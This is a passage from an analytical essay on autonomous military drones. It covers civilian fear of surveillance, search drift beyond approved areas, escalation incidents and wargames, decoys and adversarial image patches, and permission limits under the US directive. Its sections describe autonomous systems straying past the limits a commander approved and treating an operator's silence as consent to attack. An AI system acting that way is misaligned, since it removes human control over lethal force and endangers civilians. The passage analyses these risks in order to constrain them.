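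The method has clear weaknesses. The researchers could not work safely in North Waziristan, so they met residents in Pakistani cities. A legal charity that represents victims of strikes helped to find many of them, so the sample probably included too few people who were untroubled by the drones or welcomed them. In *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018), the political scientist Aqil Shah criticised human rights groups' research on the effects of drone strikes as driven by advocacy, and found little evidence that the strikes helped militants to recruit. But he was studying a different question, since people can be terrified of drones without joining a militant group.

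The interviews are good evidence that this fear exists and changes what people do, but poor evidence of how many people feel it. We also can't use them to separate fear of being watched from fear of being attacked, because the drones over North Waziristan both watched and attacked people. People who have never known a drone to attack might find the same engine noise merely annoying.

This research complicates the legal duty to verify a target, which favours looking for longer. An extra hour over a town of 20,000 people may save one lorry driver, but it also means up to 20,000 more person-hours spent under an armed aircraft. This is a reason to use the least intrusive surveillance that is enough to check the target, such as flying too high for anyone to hear the engine, but not a good reason to attack on weaker evidence.

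### Following a lead too far

A search can also drift from the conditions that people approved. Suppose a commander judges the risk of searching an industrial estate between 6 and 7 a.m. At 6:50 the vehicle drives away, and the aircraft follows because the tube should be visible at the next bend. Then it follows a second vehicle that the first driver stopped to meet. By 7:40 it is above a market town where people are putting up their stalls. The software calculated that each move was worthwhile, but the commander never judged the risk of searching over the market.

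A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can be up to 10 kilometres away after ten minutes and 20 kilometres away after twenty, so doubling the time makes the area it could be in four times as large.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, accepts that armed forces could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully in a few situations, such as against military vehicles or under the sea where there are no civilians, if they restrict the time and area enough. How much damage a faulty system can do depends on how hazardous its task is in its surroundings and how long a person takes to correct it. Drift can make both worse, because the aircraft may reach a more crowded place and lose its radio link on the way. An operator who must approve each attack can still notice that the aircraft has left the estate.

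An autonomous system can drift in what it searches for as well as where it searches. In *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Colijn and Podar (2025) describe a hypothetical surveillance drone that is ordered to track enemy movements but starts tracking aid convoys because it classes them as suspicious. It disrupts the aid and neglects real threats without firing a shot. The mistake is easy to picture because aid lorries, like military supplies, may travel in groups towards the fighting.

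### Shootdowns and collisions between states

If the aircraft follows a lead to a disputed border, a state may treat the surveillance itself as an intrusion. On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large American surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, but the United States said it had stayed in international airspace. President Trump said he called off a retaliatory strike ten minutes beforehand because the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned drone. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports that the United States responded with a cyberattack instead.

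The World (2022), an American news programme, argues that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation supports this, since he said a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference". But he also said the strike was only minutes away, so the incident was dangerous even without a crew. If flying nearer to such a border produces better pictures, software designed only to maximise picture quality will tend to fly the aircraft there.

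On 14 March 2023 two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The US military said one of them hit the drone's propeller, which forced its operators to bring it down in the water. Russia denied any contact. The drone carried no crew, so the US had nobody to rescue or bring home. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* cites the incident alongside a 2001 collision between a Chinese fighter and a crewed American EP-3 spy plane. The Chinese pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan Island, where China detained its crew.

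In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Two incidents can't show how much of the difference in Russia's response was due to the crew.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Lin-Greenberg tested this with 28 people who had military experience, divided at random into seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell during a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia. Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft in the airspace of Dakastan, an American ally, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three received the same story, except that the aircraft was crewed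 and its four crew members had died.

None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the probability of this split arising by chance would be 1 in 35. The discussions also differed. One participant joked about sending Katunia a bill for the drone, while a colonel on a team that had lost a crew said that the gloves were off. In a separate survey of 158 American officers, respondents preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

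The experiment is good evidence that a crew's death changes how American officers respond, although seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is. Katunia could not strike back, and no politicians took part. One team that lost a drone planned to escort later flights with fighter jets, which would have put crews at risk again. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken if losses continue. In another wargame, he found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down a drone because they expect little retaliation. The lost drone was unarmed and flown by people, so the results may not apply to an armed aircraft that chooses its own route.

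Drones may make incidents more common but less serious. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* describes a book in which Lin-Greenberg argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". By his account, states use drones more readily in disputes and retaliate less when they lose one. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones can lower the political threshold for using force by making it seem less risky.

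More information can also calm a crisis. Lin-Greenberg cites an argument by Mahnken, Sharp and Kim that drones can reveal an opponent's mobilisation early enough for the other side to prepare and deter an attack. A clear picture of tanks still in their barracks could also remove a reason to strike first. But the state under observation sees only more aircraft near its border, not the picture they collect.

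### RAND's wargame of 2020

RAND explored what happens when both sides use autonomous systems in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Its wargame imagined a future in which China was the dominant power in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counterbalance it. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, explains in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

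In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan's account of the game, a Chinese AI system sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American players. After the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their unmanned aircraft. The two allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China attacked their fleets with missiles and declared victory when the fleets withdrew.

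The aircraft that China shot down were there to find submarines, so the game shows how an attack on machines that gather information can lead to deaths. China may have seen little risk in destroying them because nobody was on board, but its opponents regarded the attack as the last provocation they would accept. This fits Lin-Greenberg's expectation that restraint weakens as losses mount. Wong recalls that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

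RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. According to the Sasakawa account, however, Japan and the United States mostly left decisions to people, so a person probably decided to sink the submarine, and slower machines might not have prevented it.

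RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games. The Sasakawa account also warns that the outcome depends on who plays. The game shows one way such a crisis could escalate, but not how likely this is.

### Later games

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dealt with reconnaissance more directly. It describes a 2023 game in which 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security played through a crisis with an invented nuclear rival. The organisers randomly assigned them to groups that either knew or did not know the extent of the rival's AI capabilities. Players in both kinds of group wanted more reconnaissance. They feared that the rival's automated warning systems might wrongly classify it as preparation for an attack, but judged the information worth that risk.

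The players' reasons were sensible. They expected to explain the flights through diplomats, and they thought that a program trained on past crises would rarely predict war because extra reconnaissance is common and war is rare. Like Petrov's reasoning about the five missiles, the second argument depends on a realistic starting probability. Some players in the group that lacked information worried that the rival would respond to the extra flights by sending its own forces.

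Most comparisons found no statistically significant difference between the groups. The exception came after large conventional attacks, when the group that did not know the rival's capabilities chose stronger military responses. Every group faced a rival with AI, so the games did not compare crises with and without it, and CSIS goes too far in arguing that the results count against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. With only 29 players, the games could also have missed a real effect. The rival followed a script, so the games couldn't show how a real rival would have interpreted the extra flights.

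Breaking Defense describes another game, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. Its players faced a crisis in the South China Sea in which the United States and China had both deployed large numbers of unmanned craft. They concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own craft even if China refused. Some existing rules make no sense for unmanned craft, such as the requirement for a lookout on board. Clear rules could make a craft's approach easier to interpret, which might help prevent a misunderstanding at sea like the one between the aircraft and the lorry driver.

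Language models could make it cheaper to run many games, but they may not play as people do. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. League and Dawson (2026) ran a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players and argued, in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, that the cause of escalation by AI players is still unknown. Until the cause is known, escalation in such a game could reflect the models' tendencies rather than the danger of the crisis.

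### Adding a price or a prohibition

The obvious correction is to subtract the expected harm as well as the fuel and time:

Net value of a look = value of information − fuel and time − expected harm from looking

A penalty meant to protect people on the ground can remove the check that protects the driver. Suppose the designers set the harm from a low pass at 4 and ignore fuel. At 0.8, the pass has a value of 5.2, so the software still makes it. At 0.95, the value is only 3.55, so the software skips the pass and attacks at once.

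A prohibition has the same flaw. If the rules only forbid the low pass, software that rates the vehicle at 0.95 will attack without making the pass. Both methods therefore need a second rule that if a necessary look would do too much harm, the aircraft must either check in a less harmful way or hold fire.

Numerical penalties in the software's scoring suit measurable effects that build up gradually, such as hours spent over a town. They should cover the total across all aircraft, because ten aircraft might each calculate that one more pass over the same street would do little harm. Prohibitions suit rare disasters. If crossing a border has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a war, and the designers score a war at −1,000,000, the crossing has an expected penalty of 100. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected penalty is only 1. The record of incidents is too short to show which figure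 is closer, so the software's choice would depend on a guess. People can instead decide in advance which borders it must not cross.

The effects on other people are harder to estimate than fuel use because the aircraft's instruments hardly register them. The camera can record a driver fleeing but not a family staying indoors, so a frightened street may look the same as a quiet one. If the software learned the harm of a pass only from camera footage, it could rate the most frightening passes as harmless. Interviews can provide some of the missing information, but the people most affected may live where researchers can't go. The answers may also not apply elsewhere, because a pass that brings children out to wave in one town could empty the streets in another where a missile killed a family the week before.

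## When an opponent controls what the system sees

The driver who fled from the aircraft misled its software by accident, but an opponent can do so deliberately by arranging what the aircraft sees. Good's theorem, that free information cannot lower expected utility, does not apply here because its proof assumes the scene is fixed. An opponent who knows that the aircraft gathers information, and how it responds to what it finds, can arrange the scene accordingly.

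### A game in which the better-informed side does worse

Suppose the aircraft has established that a vehicle is a launcher, and the opponent decides where to park it. For the opponent, parking beside occupied houses counts as −2 because it takes longer than parking in the open, and losing the launcher counts as −10. For the aircraft, destroying the launcher in the open counts as 10, and killing the people in the houses counts as −100. Each cell below gives the aircraft's result first and the opponent's second.

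| | Launcher in the open | Launcher beside houses |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft attacks | 10, −10 | −100, −12 |
| Aircraft holds fire | 0, 0 | 0, −2 |

If the aircraft can't see what is beside the launcher, the opponent does better by parking in the open, whatever the aircraft does. The commander can work this out, so the aircraft attacks and gains 10. If the aircraft has a camera that shows the houses, and the opponent knows it, the aircraft will attack a launcher in the open and hold fire on one beside the houses. The opponent then gets −10 in the open and −2 beside the houses, so it parks beside the houses. The aircraft gains nothing, which is 10 less than it gained without the camera, even though the camera was free.

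The loss occurs because the opponent knows about the camera. If the camera were secret, the opponent would still park in the open and the aircraft would still gain 10.

None of this justifies attacking without looking first. A commander who chose not to look would breach the duty to verify the target. The figures also leave out anything the opponent might gain from civilian deaths. If the opponent valued the resulting outrage at more than 2, it would park beside the houses whenever it expected an attack, and a commander who attacked without looking would kill the people inside.

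The same pattern appears in many games. In *Value of information in noncooperative games*, Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014) give the example of games where moving first is an advantage and seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. They prove that in almost any game, some small change in information would hurt a player, unless the possible changes are restricted. In a game from *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020), one player can buy knowledge of the other's move. When that knowledge is cheap, the other player chooses a safe option to avoid being exploited, and both end up worse off. The buyer would prefer to commit to ignoring the information.

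In a two-player contest where one side's gain is always the other's loss, better information can't hurt the side that receives it. War is rarely such a contest, since both sides lose if the aircraft hits the houses. More information can also hurt when each side is a team, and *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) includes an example in which it hurts every decision-maker on both teams.

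### Bayesian persuasion

In the parking game, the opponent changed the facts, and the aircraft saw them correctly. An opponent can also shape the evidence without changing the facts. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, as opposed to changing people's incentives or making an act easier. Persuasion is "Bayesian" when the recipient understands how the information was produced and updates their beliefs correctly.

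*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth, while the judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so will convict if that probability reaches 0.5. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but can't lie about the result.

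Out of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. With no investigation the judge acquits everyone, and with a perfect one the judge convicts 30. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones, and clears the other 40. An incriminated defendant then has a 50% chance of being guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, half of them innocent. The investigation raises convictions from 0 to 60, but the judge, who knows exactly how it works, still can't decide more than 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as with no investigation.

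The prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief. The judge ends at 0.5 in 60 cases and at 0 in 40, which averages 0.3, just as the aircraft's possible beliefs after a look averaged 0.8. The prosecutor can choose only how the beliefs vary around that average, and puts as many cases as possible exactly at the threshold. Similarly, an opponent who knows a weapon's attack threshold knows how convincing false evidence has to be.

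Suppose the opponent deploys dummy launchers that look real in a photograph. If hitting a real launcher is worth 10 and wasting a missile on a dummy is worth −1, the aircraft should attack whenever the probability that an object is a real launcher exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. Adding dummies reduces the aircraft's gain even if its software makes no error. With five dummies for each launcher, the aircraft attacks all six objects and gains 5. With ten, attacking gains nothing, because the wasted missiles cancel the value of the launcher. With more than ten, the aircraft should hold fire, and the real launcher survives.

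That is the best case for the aircraft, because the theory assumes that the observer knows how the evidence arises. An opponent in war doesn't reveal how many dummies it has. Software that assumed there were none would keep attacking even if there were 20 or 50 dummies for every launcher.

Gathering facts before listening to an interested party always helps the receiver in some simple games, but it can hurt in others. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (Whitmeyer, 2020) shows that this harm is possible once there are at least three states, three acts and two messages. The aircraft meets these conditions when it has to tell launchers, lorries and dummies apart and can attack, hold fire or ask.

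### Decoys

Before the Normandy landings, the Allies used inflatable tanks, false radio traffic and double agents in Operation Fortitude to suggest that the invasion would come at Calais. German analysts who compared the three sources would have found that they agreed, because the Allies controlled all of them.

The war in Ukraine provides recent cases, though each side disputes the other's account. In August 2024 Russia claimed to have destroyed an American-made M270 rocket launcher in Ukraine's Sumy region. According to Kyiv Post's *Czech-Made M270 MLRS Decoy Proves ‘Art of War Is Deception’*, Russian forces lost sight of the launcher after it had fired, and a drone then seemed to find it among trees. They attacked with an Iskander missile, which Kyiv Post prices at $3 million. A Czech blogger said the missile had hit an inflatable copy made by the Czech firm Inflatech. If he was right,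 the Russians had good evidence about the real launcher but applied it to the decoy. In July Russia had released video of what it called a strike on two Patriot air-defence launchers and a radar, but the commander of Ukraine's air force said these were decoys too.

In November 2026, El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* described an investigation by the British newspaper The Telegraph into Chinese-made inflatable jets, tanks and missile launchers for Russia. Some aircraft replicas reportedly cost only a few hundred dollars. The manufacturers claim that certain models also imitate the heat and radio signals of the real equipment, but a sales catalogue can't show how well this works against a trained observer. How much Russia has spent is also unknown. The Telegraph found imports worth at least $121.8 million in the relevant customs category, but TechRadar's *From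 inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* points out that this category also covers camping and sports goods.

Decoys can deceive sensors other than cameras. BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* describes a small American aircraft that can look like almost any full-sized jet on radar. Britain's Royal Air Force is buying inflatable missile batteries for training and combining them with realistic electronic signals, according to New Atlas' *RAF's blow-up missile systems simulate advanced air-defense threats*. Checking a camera image against a radio signal would therefore expose a plain balloon but might miss a decoy that imitates both.

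### Misleading patterns and planted reports

A decoy is a false object, while an adversarial patch is a printed pattern on or near a real one, computed to make an image classifier err. Researchers have put such patterns on glasses to defeat face recognition and on billboards to hide a car from a detector. They search for the pattern that causes the largest average error, often across many camera positions so that it still works when the camera moves. In the most demanding tests, they assume that the attacker knows the classifier's inner workings. An opponent may know less about a secret weapon, but patterns designed against one classifier sometimes work against another.

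The third kind of interference leaves the scene untouched and falsifies something the system consults, such as a map, a database of vehicles, a ship-tracking signal or social media. Fortitude's double agents did this to human analysts. Suppose a database labels 90% of launchers and 10% of lorries as "launcher". One such label would raise the aircraft's belief that a vehicle is a launcher from 0.8 to 0.973. If an opponent has planted "launcher" in half the entries at random, 95% of launchers and 55% of lorries will carry that label, and the correct belief is only 0.87. That is below the break-even point for an attack, but software that still uses the old error rates will attack.

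A false entry planted in a database can be harder to detect than a poor decoy, because checking the database again returns the same entry. Databases that copy from one another will also share the error, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### What a moving camera can expose

An adversarial patch usually has to work on a flat surface from a limited range of angles, while the real object behind it looks right from every angle, so a moving camera can exploit the difference. In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built a system from two neural networks. One updates an estimate of the object after each image, and the other uses that estimate to choose how to turn the camera. They trained the system on patches of random noise instead of real attacks, so it could not memorise the attackers' patterns.

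The main test was face recognition in a simulator that turned photographs of celebrities into three-dimensional heads. The attacker wore a patch covering 8% of the image and tried either to pass as someone else (impersonation) or to avoid recognition (dodging). The hardest standard attack used patterns designed to keep working when the viewpoint changed by up to 15 degrees. The system could take up to four looks.

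Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) improved the method in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* by having the system learn, through trial and error, to plan up to 16 looks. The first system chose the look that seemed most informative at each step and often returned to views it had already seen. They also tested the new system on 1,192 scanned objects of 176 kinds, with a patch covering a fifth of each object's bounding box when seen from the front.

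The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In "tailored" attacks, the researchers designed the patterns to defeat the defence as well as the classifier. The third column shows the single-image defence that did best in each test.

| Test | No defence | Best single-image defence | First moving camera | Improved moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, impersonation | 89.0 | 22.1 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
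| Faces, dodging | 98.0 | 20.4 | 13.7 | 13.5 |
| Faces, dodging, tailored | 100 | 65.2 | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Objects | 96.2 | 7.3 | Not tested | 4.3 |
| Objects, tailored | 100 | 45.1 | Not tested | 29.0 |

The moving cameras' advantage is clearest against tailored attacks. Against an ordinary attack on objects, a good single-image defence did almost as well. The face tests used only 100 pairs of identities, so the difference between 7.2% and 7.4% is not meaningful. Another tailored attack succeeded against the improved system 14.4% of the time, so 8.2% is not the worst case. The moving cameras still did much better on faces than any single-image defence, and neither lost accuracy on faces without patches.

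Results for vehicles varied more. In 360 simulated street scenes with patches on billboards, Wu and colleagues measured average precision, a score that combines missed cars and false detections. Attacks lowered it from 46.6% to between 30.6% and 34.2%, and moving the camera raised it to about 39%, recovering roughly half of the loss. In a later test with patches on the sides of 41 simulated vehicles, the undefended detector's score fell from 81% to as low as 28%, while the improved system's score stayed at about 82%.

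Rewarding the camera only for becoming more certain gave a weaker defence. The hardest standard impersonation attack succeeded 11.4% of the time against a version that Yang and colleagues trained this way, compared with 7.4% against the version trained to reduce its actual errors. They explain that a system rewarded for certainty can become confident in a wrong answer. Infotaxis and other methods that measure only bits of information might have the same problem.

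Moving the camera did not correct every failure. A patch over the face of a green doll made the system classify the doll as broccoli from every view, because the patch hid the features that mattered. The system also stayed uncertain when a patch coincided with conditions unlike those in its training. Yang and colleagues report no results for an attack on the improved system's whole sequence of views, which a well-informed opponent would want to try.

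All these tests took place in simulators, where the camera could move without using fuel, frightening anyone or giving the target time to leave. The opponent chose a pattern once and didn't react to the camera. Most importantly for a weapon, every test with a patch had a real face, object or car for the camera to recognise, so a better view could reveal what it was. Another photograph wouldn't expose an inflatable launcher that looks real from all sides. That may take a different kind of evidence, such as whether the launcher leaves tracks when it moves.

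### Baiting a search

Even an imperfect extra look makes deception more expensive. Suppose a view from the side exposes 80% of the dummies and never makes a launcher look like a dummy. The opponent now needs 50 dummies per launcher instead of ten to cancel the value of attacking, because only ten of the 50 will still look like launchers. Alternatively, it can buy fewer dummies that also look convincing from the side, but each should cost more than a balloon painted for one camera angle.

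But at five minutes per look, the aircraft needs four and a quarter hours to check one launcher and 50 dummies. According to El Español, Russia's decoys are partly meant to make Ukraine use intelligence resources to verify each target before it wastes any missiles. A decoy can therefore help the opponent even when the aircraft identifies it correctly.

An opponent can also use bait to draw the aircraft away. In the earlier calculation, a look was worth 3.55 when the probability of a launcher was 0.95 and about 7.3 when it was 0.909. If software always takes the most valuable look, it will leave a likely launcher at 0.95 to inspect a more ambiguous object at 0.909, and an opponent who knows this can put the ambiguous object far down the road. The software's calculation may be correct for the two objects, but it wrongly treats the uncertainty as accidental when the opponent created it.

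The worst use of bait is to get a protected object attacked. When the aircraft puts the probability that an object is a military target at 0.8, it holds fire unless it looks again. If an opponent knows which sign the aircraft will treat as decisive and places it on a civilian lorry, the second look raises the probability to 0.973 and the aircraft attacks. The opponent's conduct would be unlawful, but the attacker would still have a duty to verify the target. The decoy cases from Ukraine show that armies will spend money to exploit the way an enemy observes, but those cases concern wasted missiles, so they don't show how often anyone has tried to get a protected object attacked.

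### Looking at random

Keeping the search rule secret helps until an opponent has watched enough flights to work it out, or has captured a munition. Randomising the rule can help even if the opponent knows it. Suppose there is time for one look at a possible dummy, from the north or the south, and the opponent can make the dummy convincing from only one side. A look from that side never exposes the dummy, while a look from the other side exposes it with a probability of 0.9 if that side is the north and 0.6 if it is the south.

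If the aircraft always takes the better view, from the north, the opponent finishes the north side of the dummies and the aircraft exposes none of them. If it looks from the north 40% of the time and from the south 60%, it exposes 36% of the dummies whichever side the opponent finishes (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.6 × 0.6). The aircraft has to use the worse view more often because otherwise the opponent could gain by finishing the north side.

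When a less careful opponent leaves dummies unfinished on both sides, the random rule exposes only 72% of them, while always looking from the north exposes 90%. Randomising therefore exposes more dummies overall only if more than a third come from an opponent who has learned the aircraft's habits and prepared for them.

Moving the camera at random also worked worse in experiments on faces. With the same network interpreting the images, Wu and colleagues found that 30.8% of the hardest standard impersonation attacks succeeded when the camera moved at random, but only 11.3% when a learned policy chose its moves. Tailoring the attack barely raised the success rate against random movement, to 31.1%, but raised it to 15.6% against the learned policy. This is consistent with an attacker exploiting the policy's learned habits, although the policy still did much better than random movement. The results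 suggest choosing at random among useful views, with calculated probabilities, rather than among all possible views.

Randomising also works only if the opponent can't see the choice in time to respond. A change of zoom gives no warning, but people on the ground may watch an aircraft for several minutes as it flies round to the south.

A lorry driver might reasonably object that his life should not depend on a random draw that gave the aircraft the worse view of his vehicle. The legal duty to do everything feasible supports his objection. If there is time, the aircraft should look from both sides, which would also expose the unfinished side of a dummy without the need for a draw. The draw matters when there isn't time for both looks, and an opponent can cause this by deploying 50 cheap dummies. Choosing the view at random may then be the best way to search, but a positive result from the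 worse view is still weaker evidence, so the aircraft may have to hold fire where the better view would have justified an attack.

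## Setting limits on information gathering and testing them

A commander can settle many of these choices before the flight by writing down which looks the aircraft may take by itself, which need a person's approval and which it may never take. The table shows such limits for a search of an industrial estate between 6 and 7 a.m. Its figures are invented, and a real commander would base them on trials and knowledge of the area.

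| Information action | Permission | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Re-examine stored footage | Allowed | Before flying anywhere new |
| Change zoom, or switch between daylight and infrared | Allowed | None |
| Check the surroundings for people | Allowed, and required before any attack | Everything within 200 metres, at most 30 seconds before a request to fire |
| Fly to another viewpoint | Allowed | Over the estate, until 7 a.m., too high for people below to hear |
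| Consult other drones and databases | Allowed | Sources on an approved list |
| Ask the operator | Allowed, and required before any attack | The software may not skip the question to save time |
| Follow the vehicle off the estate | With approval | 5 kilometres and 10 minutes, never over the market town |
| Switch on the radar | With approval | Three pulses in total, shared by all aircraft on the mission |
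| Descend for a closer view | With approval | Once per vehicle, not over houses; the driver's reaction doesn't count as evidence |
| Follow a second vehicle, or look for another type of target | With approval | A new approval each time |
| Cross the border | Forbidden | |
| Search the street's phone traffic | Forbidden | |
| Fire a shot to see who runs | Forbidden | |
| Anything else | Forbidden | |

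The last row covers anything the designers did not foresee. It works only if the software builds its plans from a list of actions. A learned controller that sends steering commands directly has no such list, so engineers would have to check the results of its commands, such as height and position.

A separate program, which the planner can't change, should check each proposed action against the table and block any that break its limits. A penalty in the planner's scoring isn't enough, because a prohibited action can still score highest if the information is valuable enough. The program also has to check where each action will lead. At 150 kilometres an hour, an aircraft flying towards the border from one kilometre away will reach it in 24 seconds, so checking only its present position may leave too little time to turn.

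Some limits exist only in procedure. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. The firm's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still decides whether it attacks. Because the drone remains capable of attacking on its own, a reviewer should find out which limits in the table the software enforces and which depend on people following instructions.

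### Separate authority to look and to fire

Permission to gather information should never include permission to fire. An operator who lets an aircraft follow a suspected launcher for ten minutes has judged that following it is safe, but has not judged that it is a launcher. If the same button authorised both following and firing, a cautious operator who only wanted a better photograph could authorise an attack.

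The two permissions also need different terms. Permission to look covers an area, a period and a list of actions. Permission to fire should cover one object, and should lapse if the camera loses that object or if people come near it. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance flight saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. Under the American definitions, it is unclear whether the swarm may search for the individual tanks. With separate permissions, the swarm could look for them inside its area, but the permission to fire would have lapsed when the formation broke up.

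Software that may attack once it reaches a threshold has an incentive to avoid further looks after that point. Separate authority also removes this incentive, because skipping required looks has no benefit if the software can't request permission to fire until it has completed them.

### The American requirement to stop or ask

The table needs a fallback for when the system has used all its permitted looks and the vehicle's identity is still in doubt. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a period, an area and other constraints that match commanders' and operators' intentions. A system that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

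The 2023 wording is stricter than the Department of Defense's 2012 wording, which mentioned only a time limit and required a system merely to "seek" operator input. Under the 2012 wording, sending a question could have counted as seeking input even if no answer came. However, the 2012 text also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from responding to a lost communications link by selecting and attacking targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 text omits this rule, although its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still implies the same restriction.

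The main gap for information gathering is that the directive's duty to stop or ask the operator may not apply until an engagement begins. The directive defines an unintended engagement as a use of force, so an aircraft that strays over the market while only searching has arguably not begun an engagement. The permission table should therefore apply the same rule to searches, so that an aircraft that can't stay within its limits stops searching or gets an answer from the operator.

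Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Their checks before development include whether the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". A changed version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. A retrained camera controller could need one because it changes what evidence the weapon collects, but its developer might well class it as a minor update. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review, however freely they choose what to observe. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

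The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Just Security still described the update as pending in July, but a newer text may since have replaced the 2023 wording. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new definition should treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which would include unarmed surveillance drones that the 2023 text leaves out.

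Congress may put some of these rules into law. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would require human supervision, a way to intervene in or end an operation, and a fail-safe that allows manual control, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The House version is less specific, and Liang considered the Senate draft's path through Congress uncertain. The draft's prospects may have improved since. Senator Jack Reed, who introduced the bill that the draft largely follows, is in line to chair the committee from January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

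### What silence means

The requirement to "obtain" operator input matters in practice when the operator doesn't reply. Suppose the aircraft asks about 100 vehicles, of which 80 are launchers and 20 are lorries. The operator answers three-quarters of the questions in time, approving attacks on 90% of the launchers and, by mistake, on 10% of the lorries.

If the aircraft treats the operator's silence as a no, it attacks 54 launchers and an average of 1.5 lorries. Treating silence as a yes means it also attacks every vehicle the operator didn't get to, for a total of 74 launchers and an average of 6.5 lorries. With the values used throughout the invented case (10 for hitting a launcher and −100 for hitting a lorry), the average result per vehicle falls from 3.9 to 0.9. An opponent who could delay the operator's replies would lower the second result further.

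Some systems treat an operator's silence as consent, even when nobody describes them that way. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, the American military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If those actions include attacks, the operator has to notice a mistake and object in time, and one who is looking at another screen has in effect agreed to the attack. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

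The aircraft should hold fire by default, but it could then leave, wait too far away to be heard, or pass the vehicle's position to another unit. The commander should choose one of these before the flight and reserve fuel for it, because an aircraft that has used up its fuel looking can no longer wait or fly home.

### The operator as a source of information

Operators make errors, as sensors do, and their error rates depend partly on what the machine shows them. A commander who sees three photographs of a launcher may not know that the aircraft took 30. Suppose the vehicle is a lorry, and each photograph has an independent 10% chance of making it look like a launcher. The aircraft will then take at least three misleading photographs 59% of the time. In those cases, if the software shows the commander only the three photographs that best match its target profile, all three will look like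 a launcher and the commander will not see the other 27.

Labels cause a similar problem. Suppose the software wrongly labels 100 lorries as launchers. An operator who judges the photographs without seeing the label, and makes independent mistakes about 10% of the time, would stop 90 of those attacks. An operator who accepts the label half the time, and judges the other photographs equally well, would stop only 45. In both cases, the record would list a person's approval for every attack that went ahead.

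Automation bias is well documented. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The students without the aid did better on the monitoring part. Those with it missed events that it did not flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

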